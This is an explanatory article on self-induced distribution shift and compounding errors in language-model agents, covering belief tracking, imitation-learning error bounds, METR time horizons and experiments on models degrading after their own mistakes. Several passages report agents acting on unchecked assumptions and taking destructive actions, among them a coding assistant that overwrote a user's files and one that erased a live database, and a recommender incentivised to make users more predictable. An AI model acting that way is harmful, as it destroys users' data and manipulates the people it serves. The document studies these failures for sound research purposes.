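# Self-induced distribution shift and compounding errors in language-model agents

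## How an agent's own actions change what it sees next

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing again. The action might be a terminal command, a click on a web page, a database query or a message to a customer. Each result depends on the action before it, so an agent partly produces its own inputs. A mistake at the third step can therefore affect everything the model reads from the fourth step on.

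Self-induced distribution shift occurs when a model's own earlier actions make the situations it meets in use differ from those it saw in training. Compounding error occurs when early mistakes make later ones more likely or more serious, so that total error grows with the length of a run. Much of the research on both problems reflects the hope that an agent's uncertainty will signal trouble early enough for the agent to stop, start over or ask a person.

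### The agent loop

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, defines a task as a desired end state and a criterion for checking that the agent has reached it. It separates the agent (the model and the prompting that turns its output into actions) from the harness (the surrounding software that runs commands, stores memory and handles retries). A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt at a task.

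At each step, the model reads the history, which contains the task and every action and result so far, and writes the next action. The harness carries out the action, which may change the files or the database, and the environment returns an observation, such as the output of a command. The harness adds the action and the observation to the history, which the model reads at the next step.

In an invented example of how this can go wrong, an agent has to switch an online shop's postage code from grams to kilograms. One file, `weights.py`, returns a parcel's weight, and another, `shipping.py`, multiplies that weight by a price. The agent runs a search-and-replace command on `weights.py` to divide the returned weight by 1,000. But its search text has one space where the file has two, so the command changes nothing and ends without an error message or any other output. The agent assumes the edit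 worked. It replaces the price per gram in `shipping.py` with a price per kilogram, writes a customs form that prints the weight "in kg", and updates the documentation. Because `weights.py` still returns grams, the shop now charges as much to send a 500-gram parcel as it should for a 500-kilogram one.

### Environment state, history and belief

The environment state is the actual condition of the environment, where `weights.py` still returns grams. The history is what the model reads, here a replace command followed by an empty reply. The belief is what the agent's text and actions imply about the environment, here that `weights.py` returns kilograms. We use "belief" without implying an inner life. The history is accurate, and the error came from how the agent interpreted the empty reply.

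In *EvoBelief* (2026), the environment has a hidden state $s_t$ at time $t$ and emits an observation $o_t$. The agent takes an action $a_t$, the history is $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, and $z_t$ is what the agent currently takes to be true. The model chooses $a_t$ from $h_t$, so it has access to $s_t$ only through observations. An agent that never reopens a file gets no new observation of it. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "environment state" for both the interaction log and the underlying database, while noting that the agent has full access to the log but can see only part of the database, through its tools.

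In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2026) measure how far an agent's belief is from the true state. They use one fixed rule to extract the state implied by the agent's behaviour from the interaction log, and a second rule to build the true state from simulator records, databases or audit logs. The error $e_t$ is a weighted distance between the two states, and fidelity is $F_t = 1 - e_t$. They also record whether each action is valid where it occurs ($L_t = 1$) or not ($L_t = 0$). The difference $L_t - F_t$, which they call the "local–global gap", is large when an agent takes valid actions based on a mistaken belief about the state. Suppose the shop's code can be described by four yes-or-no facts of equal weight, and the agent has one of them wrong. The error is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, so fidelity is 0.5, and if the next edit is valid, the gap is also 0.5. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose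 assistants, Song and Cai found the largest gap, 0.857, at the intermediate conclusions.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes three sources of bad actions: misidentifying the state, preferring the wrong outcome, and acting against the available information. The shop agent misidentifies the state, but it has the right goal and reasons soundly from what it believes.

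### Distribution shift, and the kind an agent causes

Distribution shift is a change in the data a system meets, most importantly between training and use. The inputs may change (covariate shift), or the right answer for a given input may change (concept shift). Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a crash predictor that learns from summer data and then encounters snowy roads. This shift comes from the weather and would happen without the predictor.

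Krueger and his co-authors coined "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. Their main example is a recommender system scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving moderate readers away. The researchers were mainly concerned with incentives to cause such shift, and built a small test for them. A learner forecasts two random quantities that average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. However, a forecast above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, which lowers future error. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent gave the intended answer. When the researchers added an outer loop that copies the best-scoring learners over the worst, the learners often forecast above 0.5 instead.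 Krueger and colleagues also point out that such shift need not be bad. For example, a collision alarm that works changes its own data by preventing collisions.

Self-induced shift is narrower in a language-model agent than in the recommender, because the agent changes its own next input within a single run rather than a population of users over many rounds. The agent also needs no incentive to cause the shift, since the shop agent gains nothing from its failed edit.

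For a language model, the relevant situation is everything it has read so far. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) calls this full context the "state" (it corresponds to the history above, not to the environment state) and writes $d^{\pi}$ for the distribution of contexts that a model with policy $\pi$ produces through its own choices. If the model learned from expert demonstrations, with contexts distributed as $d^{E}$, then $d^{\pi}$ differs from $d^{E}$ as soon as the model acts differently from the expert. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, describe an agent that learns to book flights from successful bookings alone. It has never seen the page that the website shows after someone enters an invalid date, so once it makes that mistake, it is more likely to make another. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) contrasts this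 with a passive model, whose inputs vary independently of one another. An agent's shifts cascade because an unusual observation alters the next action, which alters the next observation.

### Unfamiliar situations and familiar-looking ones

Runs can go wrong in two different ways after an early mistake. In one, the agent reaches a situation unlike its training data. Suppose the shop's tests had failed. The agent adds a division by 1,000 in `shipping.py`, then another in the customs form, then undoes the first. Twenty steps later, the code mixes grams and kilograms in three places and the history is mostly error messages and half-reverted patches, a combination that few demonstrations contain.

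In the other case, the agent's belief is wrong even though its history looks like that of a successful run. This happens in the original example, where the old tests do not cover the conversion. Each edit is tidy and the tests pass, but the history does not match a file the agent has not reopened.

The second kind is well documented. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one run, the agent issues a command at step 2 to move into a code repository. The command fails without output, and the agent proceeds as if it had worked, building a website in the wrong directory. The first error message appears at step 23. Across the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. The most common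 cause, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. Human annotators assigned these labels with access to the whole run, so the figures don't show whether anyone could have recognized the decisive error when it happened.

The same thing has happened outside the laboratory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, a product manager reported in July 2025 that Google's coding assistant had failed to create a directory, carried on as though it existed, and overwritten all but one of his files in a series of move operations.

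Sometimes an agent's choice of command produces a misleading observation. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes coding agents that followed an outdated instruction for running tests. The test program found no tests and exited with an error, but the agents had passed its output through a second command that trims long text, and the shell reported that command's success instead. In 19 of 40 such runs with Claude Sonnet, the first check of the fix ran no tests. The outdated instructions did not change whether the agents fixed the bug, so the misleading result did little harm here.

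In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026), agents' beliefs about a simulated world usually went wrong before their actions did. The agents wrote out their picture of the world at every step, and the study compared it with the true one. Among collapsed runs near the point where success drops sharply, a sustained loss of accuracy came before the first invalid action in 71–78% of cases, with a median lead of two steps. In nearly all the other cases, both began at the same step. The models were small (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini) and the worlds were puzzles, so the study is better evidence for the order of these failures than for the exact lead.

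Newer agents still have this problem. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents extend a software feature in stages, each building on the agent's own earlier code, without telling them whether a stage had passed its hidden tests. Agents got the next stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing one. Some of that gap must come from hard features, which cause failures in both early and late stages. But the researchers also found defects inherited from earlier code in 72.9% of the failed later stages, and the agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. More thinking may not help with such errors. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) argues that the information needed to correct an agent's mistaken belief has to come from the environment.

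### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, where no amount of further data improves on a forecast of 50% heads. An example of epistemic uncertainty is a coin that has either two heads or two tails, with no hint as to which. The forecast is again 50% heads, but a single toss shows which kind of coin it is.

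A common formula splits total uncertainty into the average uncertainty that would remain if one knew the true model (aleatoric) and the amount that learning the true model would remove (epistemic). Uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of an even two-way choice. Both coins have one bit of total uncertainty, which is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the trick coin.

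The division is less settled than the formula suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a learner in the same situation as someone holding the trick coin. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining candidate models, which makes it maximal here. Others define it by the number of candidates left, which makes it close to minimal because only two remain. A third group measures distance from the training data. Agents blur the division further because they can act to reduce uncertainty that looks irreducible, for example by asking the user what an ambiguous request meant.

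The shop agent's ignorance about `weights.py` is epistemic by any ordinary standard, since opening the file would end it. But the agent is confident that the edit went through. If its behaviour implies 99% confidence, its total uncertainty on that point is about 0.08 bits, even though the belief is false.

### Calibration and AUROC

Two measures tell whether a confidence score is any good, and they can disagree.

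Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An agent that gives 100 runs an 80% chance of success is calibrated on those runs if 80 succeed, and overconfident by 25 points if 55 do. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups similar forecasts and averages the gaps between forecast and observed success rates, weighted by the number of runs in each group. Suppose 48 of 60 runs forecast at 80% succeed (no gap), and 20 of 40 runs forecast at 60% succeed (a gap of 10 points). The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

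AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on ranking. For a warning score, it is the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the failed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

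An agent that succeeds in 70% of its runs and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores can't be used to decide which runs to stop. Dividing every score in the last example by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the scores inaccurate as probabilities.

### Why people want a warning signal

Deference means handing a decision to a person or a more trusted system instead of acting. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that the coding tool Claude Code erased a live database with years of course data while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update a website. The agent's false picture of the system came from a setup mistake on a new laptop, not from its own earlier actions. Grigorev recovered the data and wrote afterwards that he had relied too much on the agent and removed checks that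 should have prevented the deletion. Claude Code can defer to its user by asking permission before it acts, but some programmers prefer to let it run without asking, partly to save time.

A good uncertainty signal would make that choice easier, since the agent could interrupt people only when it had reason to. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe the need as knowing when to trust an agent and when it should defer, re-plan, ask or stop. They add that the estimate has to be available during the run, because a score on the final answer comes too late. In the failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median time between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step.

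Whether an agent's uncertainty at each step rises as errors accumulate is an open empirical question. There is some reason to expect a rise in runs that drift into unfamiliar territory, if uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. A rise is harder to predict in runs that look ordinary, because a per-step score measures how unsure the model is about $a_t$ given $h_t$, and the agent's mistaken reading of $h_t$ is already part of what it reasons from. For example, an agent that wrongly believes `weights.py` returns kilograms can be confident that `shipping.py` should use a price per kilogram, because that edit does follow from its belief.

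## How small error rates add up over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, mistakes at different steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the run. A run of $t$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^t$. At $p = 0.99$, the success rate is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500 steps.

Setting $p^t = 0.5$ gives the length at which half of all runs succeed:

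$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, an agent has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error at $p = 0.99$, and about 693 steps at $p = 0.999$. For small error rates, this number is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can take about ten times as many steps. The number falls sharply when a higher chance of success is required. At $p = 0.99$, an agent can take 22 steps with an 80% chance of success, but only one step with a 99% chance.

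The formula assumes a constant error rate, independence and no recovery. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of those mistakes before they do harm, only 0.1% of steps contain a fatal mistake, and $t_{50}$ rises from 69 to 693. In the postage example, the failed edit would have been harmless if the agent had reopened `weights.py` before changing the price. Dependence between steps also changes the result, because mistakes with a shared cause tend to fall in the same runs, leaving more of the other runs without errors.

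### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that autoregressive language models are doomed. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and read their own output before choosing the next. If each token has a chance $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. LeCun argued that only a major redesign could fix this.

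One reply is that a model can correct its own mistakes. It can write a faulty line of algebra, redo the line after noticing an absurd result, and still reach the correct answer. A defender of the argument could redefine $e$ as the chance of a mistake that the model never repairs. The formula would then hold, but such mistakes are rarer, and we could no longer infer $e$ from the model's rate of ordinary mistakes.

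Another reply is that $e$ need not stay constant. If the chance of a fatal mistake at position $t$ is $e_t$, the probability of a correct answer is the product of all the terms $(1-e_t)$, which tends to zero only if the sum of the $e_t$ grows without limit. If $e_t$ starts at 1% and falls with the square of $t$, for example, the product stays above 98% for an answer of any length. Nobody has shown that real error rates fall like that, but the example shows that exponential failure follows from assuming that the error rate stays above some fixed minimum, not simply from writing one token at a time. Even if there is such a minimum, its size matters. At about seven fatal mistakes per million tokens, half of 100,000-token answers would be correct.

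### Imitators that cannot get back on track

The formula $p^t$ gives the chance of a run with no fatal mistake, but not how much goes wrong after such a mistake. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied this second quantity in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by predicting what an expert did in recorded demonstrations. They showed in 2010 that the imitator's total error can grow with the square of the number of steps, because it learns from situations the expert reached and its own actions can lead it to different ones.

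Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) summarize the reasoning in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. A run has $H$ steps (the horizon), the imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in each situation the expert would have met, and it loses one point for every bad step. If it recovers immediately from each mistake, it loses $\varepsilon H$ points on average.

Now suppose it is completely lost after its first mistake. That mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and then $H-t+1$ steps are bad, counting the mistake itself. The expected number of bad steps is

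$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \;=\; H-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{H}\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

Since $(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ is at most 1, the sum is at most $\varepsilon(H + (H-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon H(H+1)/2$, which grows with the square of $H$. The sum also cannot exceed $H$, because a run has only $H$ steps that can go wrong.

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the imitator that recovers at once makes 1 bad step on average, and the one that never recovers makes about 37. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

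| Steps in the run | Expected bad steps, immediate recovery | Expected bad steps, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |

When an imitator can't recover from a mistake, doubling the run from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. The growth slows in longer runs, because almost every imitator makes a mistake early and nearly all the remaining steps are bad.

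Real cases fall between the two columns. An imitator that needs $k$ steps to recover from a mistake has an expected total error of at most about $\varepsilon H k$, which is again proportional to the length of the run. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe this with a recoverability parameter, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The parameter is small for a bad edit that one command can undo and large for a deleted database with no backup. When it is small, DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the situations the learner reaches, keeps total error proportional to $H$.

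### When training can avoid the amplification

Ross and Bagnell's result left open whether the quadratic growth came from a poor learning method or from the problem itself, because their worst case involved one particular flawed imitator. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that ordinary behaviour cloning (plain supervised learning on the demonstrations) would solve the same example perfectly after a single demonstration.

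Rajaraman and colleagues proved a more general limit: for any learner, there is some task where its expected shortfall from the expert is at least of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible situations, $H$ the length of the run, and $N$ the number of demonstrations. In such a task, doubling the length of the run takes four times as many demonstrations to keep the shortfall the same. The limit applies even if the learner can ask the expert for the right action throughout $N$ practice runs. In situations it didn't meet in training, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor what its own actions will cause, and the proof builds a task where such situations lead to lasting losses. When the learner knows how the environment responds to each action, the researchers' algorithm reduces the growth to $H^{3/2}$ or better.

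This setting is pessimistic in that nothing the learner finds out about one situation carries over to another, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters in every situation. Foster and colleagues studied learners that share parameters this way, trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual action. Language models are usually trained on text with the same loss.

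Their analysis concerns whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert somewhere in 10% of full runs, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Fifty demonstrations will then contain at least one that contradicts the candidate with probability $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or about 99.5%. This is true whether each run has 10 steps or 1,000, so longer runs need not produce more undetected departures. The resulting bound on the shortfall is of order

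$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of demonstrations. The length of the run does not appear. If reward accrues at every step, then $R = H$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $H$, not to its square. A learner with a separate rule for each time step has far more candidate policies, so that $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $H$ and the quadratic growth returns. That is why the result does not contradict the 2020 limit.

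Foster and colleagues also trained models to imitate a simulated walking robot and a player of the Atari game Beam Rider, over runs of different lengths. With total reward rescaled to the same range, the shortfall in reward did not grow with length, and in Beam Rider it shrank slightly. Their small language-generation experiments gave broadly similar but less clear-cut results.

The guarantee holds only if the set of candidate policies contains the expert's. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the case where it does not, called misspecification. They measure the distance between the model's distribution over sequences and the true distribution. In one of their constructions, the best available model has a squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$, but training with the logarithmic loss selects a model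 whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the sequence length in tokens. Ignoring constants, a best possible value of 0.001 becomes 0.01 for sequences of 10 tokens and 0.5 for sequences of 500.

In principle, the training data contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator that stays within a constant factor of the best available model at any length, but it takes too much computation to be practical. For any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, the factor grows in proportion to $H$ in the worst case. They also show that, for a simple class of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can stop the factor from growing.

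This partly supports LeCun's conclusion, since error amplification can be hard to train away. But Rohatgi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the training objective and the amount of computation required. Any distribution over sequences can be written as a series of next-token choices, including the good distribution that the impractical estimator would find.

### Which assumptions fit language-model agents

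Some of the favourable assumptions hold for language-model agents. The same network chooses the action at every step, as Foster and colleagues require. Many agent tasks are also pass or fail, which caps the total reward at 1. With that cap, even Ross and Bagnell's reasoning gives a loss of at most $\varepsilon H$, because a failed task counts only once, no matter how many bad steps it contains.

The model class probably does not contain the expert. A programmer recording a demonstration may remember why the shop stores weights in grams, but that memory is not in the history the model reads. Rohatgi and colleagues list such hidden information as a source of misspecification, along with training a small model on a stronger model's outputs. Human experts also vary in what they do. Foster and colleagues found that when experts choose at random among actions and reward accrues at every step, quadratic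 growth is sometimes unavoidable, though a condition similar to recoverability restores proportional growth.

The imitation bounds are also limited because they describe how far an agent falls short of an expert. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning on the agents' own runs too, which exposes the agents to their own mistakes and can make them better than the expert. The theory is more useful for identifying what makes errors accumulate than for predicting an actual failure rate.

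Whether agents recover depends on the kind of mistake. A clear error message prompts the agent to retry a failed command, but a mistaken belief may go uncorrected for the rest of the run. Agents in the FeatureArc experiments rarely noticed their earlier errors. The no-recovery column is the better guide for mistaken beliefs.

### The half-life model and its critics

Researchers can rarely count the chances for error in a real task, so they roughly measure its length by how long a person takes to complete it. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines an agent's 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the time humans take to complete tasks on which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR runs each agent several times on software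 tasks (228 in the version they examined). It then fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human completion time, and the horizon is where the curve crosses 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a simpler curve would fit about as well. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, as $p^t$, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for a success rate $q$ is $\ln q / \ln 0.5$ times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long and the 99% horizon about one seventieth as long. METR had estimated horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25,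 which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of tasks at 12 hours. A constant hazard (the chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far) would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours.

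In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites another researcher's fits of a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter $k$ lets the hazard fall ($k<1$) or rise ($k>1$) during a task. Estimates of $k$ for agents clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. A declining hazard changes the predictions little near the 50% horizon but a great deal far from it. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the constant-hazard model predicts a success rate of 0.4% on eight-hour tasks, while a Weibull curve with $k=0.6$ predicts 9%. The task length at which the agent would be 99% reliable is 52 seconds under the constant-hazard model and about 3 seconds under the Weibull curve. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord regards these high-reliability horizons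 as deeply uncertain.

The apparent decline may not reflect what happens within a task. If half of all tasks had a half-life of one hour and the other half had a half-life of eight hours, with a constant hazard in each, 29% of all attempts would fail in the first hour. Only 9% of those that survived eight hours would fail in the ninth, because nearly all of them would be attempts at the easier tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved that curves of METR's type cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task, no matter how precise the measurements are.

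Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard is constant. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at the same one-hour task should both succeed 50% of the time, because getting through one hour twice is as hard as getting through two hours once. If both succeed 55% of the time, two one-hour runs are easier than one two-hour run, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task.

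Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no evidence of a declining hazard in any of the main analyses. In the older data release, pairs of runs launched at different times pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models, including o3 and GPT-5. Results from the newer release are less clear. The same comparison pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five frontier models where it was possible, but a broader comparison, restricted to tasks with directly measured human times, did so for none of the ten.

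Compounding errors would produce a rising hazard, but inferring them from that pattern assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task continued for another two hours. The same pattern would appear if long tasks were harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbs for longer tasks. Zhao proposes separating the two explanations by running agents on the same task cut off at several different lengths.

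### Why horizons can grow quickly while errors still compound

Horizons have risen very fast. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that treating the human completion times differently changed METR's doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

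Errors can still compound while horizons grow exponentially. For a single agent, $p^t$ declines exponentially as tasks get longer, while the growth in horizons occurs across a series of better agents. Because $t_{50}$ is inversely proportional to the error rate, halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

Suppose an hour of work takes 69 steps. An agent with a one-hour horizon is then right 99% of the time at each step. A 27-hour horizon requires 99.96% accuracy per step, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the horizon 27 times as long. Under the constant-hazard model, the improved agent would still fail three quarters of 54-hour tasks, and it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

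The improvement could also come from repairing mistakes. An agent that still made mistakes in 1% of its steps, but repaired 96% of those mistakes before they did harm, would have nearly the same horizon.

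## Whether language models do worse after their own mistakes

The formula $p^t$ gives every step the same chance of error, whatever happened before it. In practice, accuracy per step may fall as a run goes on. One proposed cause is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its history contains its own earlier mistakes. If models do this, correcting an early mistake also makes errors less likely in later steps.

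Falling accuracy alone doesn't show self-conditioning, because it has at least three other possible causes. Models do worse with long histories, whatever those histories contain. The late steps of a task may be harder than the early ones. And hard tasks tend to produce long runs, so comparing long runs with short ones partly compares hard tasks with easy ones.

### Planting errors in a running sum

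*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds that to a running total and reports the new total. The researchers drew the words at random, so a late turn requires the same lookup and addition as an early one, though the total may have more digits.

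A turn counts as correct if the model correctly updates its own previous total, so one early mistake does not make every later answer wrong. For example, if the true total is 40, the model has reported 45, and the next word is worth 10, then 55 counts as correct.

The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Models stayed nearly perfect when they only had to do lookups or only had to do additions, so the difficulty was in keeping track of the total.

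To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and his co-authors replaced the model's earlier answers with planted ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They kept the number of turns and the format the same at every error rate. Accuracy was lower than at turn 1 even when all the planted answers were correct, which suggests that the length of the history reduces accuracy. It dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, which suggests that the errors themselves also reduce it.

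Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text. A long list of wrong totals is likely to be followed by another, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

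### Models that think before answering

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to write out their reasoning before each answer, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may have reasoned about each turn afresh because the software deletes their earlier reasoning from the history. The experiment can't separate the two because both conditions applied to the Qwen3 thinking models, though the researchers noticed that the models never referred to their earlier answers in their reasoning. A model can ignore those answers in this task because the history still contains every word it needs to recalculate the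 total, but an agent that has overwritten a file can't undo the damage by ignoring its earlier output.

Gemma 3 models still did worse after planted errors when they were asked to reason step by step. Telling models to recheck their previous total before each update helped Gemma 3 in the early turns. But the extra text filled its context window (the maximum amount of text it can read) sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking, partly because they made arithmetic errors while doing it.

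Removing old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going longer when it saw only the most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. This works because the latest total summarizes everything before it. But a coding agent that kept only its last few steps could lose the record of which files it had changed.

### Removing a model's replies from conversations

Later experiments removed models' real replies instead of planting false ones. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. They replayed the user's messages to five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, but replaced each model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

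The gain did not come from shortening the history. In a subset of 264 conversations, it was 0.069 with the one-word replacement and 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of the original reply. However, the procedure removes correct replies as well as wrong ones, so it measures the effect of the model's own text rather than specifically the effect of its mistakes.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where revealing the task gradually had lowered the score. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates the harm from individual replies, because the researchers had selected conversations with poor results and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have improved by chance.

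*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether models do worse late in a dialogue because the questions get harder. Three models, none newer than 2025, tracked budgets, stock and similar quantities through 100-turn dialogues whose questions stayed equally difficult. Accuracy still fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, so harder questions can't explain the fall. Accuracy was 0.52–0.59 higher when a correct summary of the current state replaced the transcript. But the summary was short as well as correct, so the length of the history could explain the fall.

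In a separate experiment on 48 maths problems, Şenol kept the user's messages and removed only the model's replies. The success rate rose from 69% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini and from 6% to 35% for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. When its replies were left in, Mistral-7B often kept saying that it needed more information after the user had supplied everything. Most of its earlier replies had been reasonable when it wrote them. A model can therefore do worse by continuing a pattern in its own replies, even if the pattern did not begin as a mistake.

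### When the mistake is still in the environment

In the running-sum task, a wrong answer exists only in the history. An agent's mistake may also have changed a file or a database, and cleaning the history does not undo that change. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the history and the environment separately and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue runs, most of which another model had started.

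In one experiment, researchers saved 319 runs at a point where an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. Another model then took over, with either the original history or an edited one. With the original history, it got 50% of the next few entries right. Those entries usually included the wrong one it had inherited. When the researchers edited the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid, accuracy fell to 44%. Adding a user note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content.

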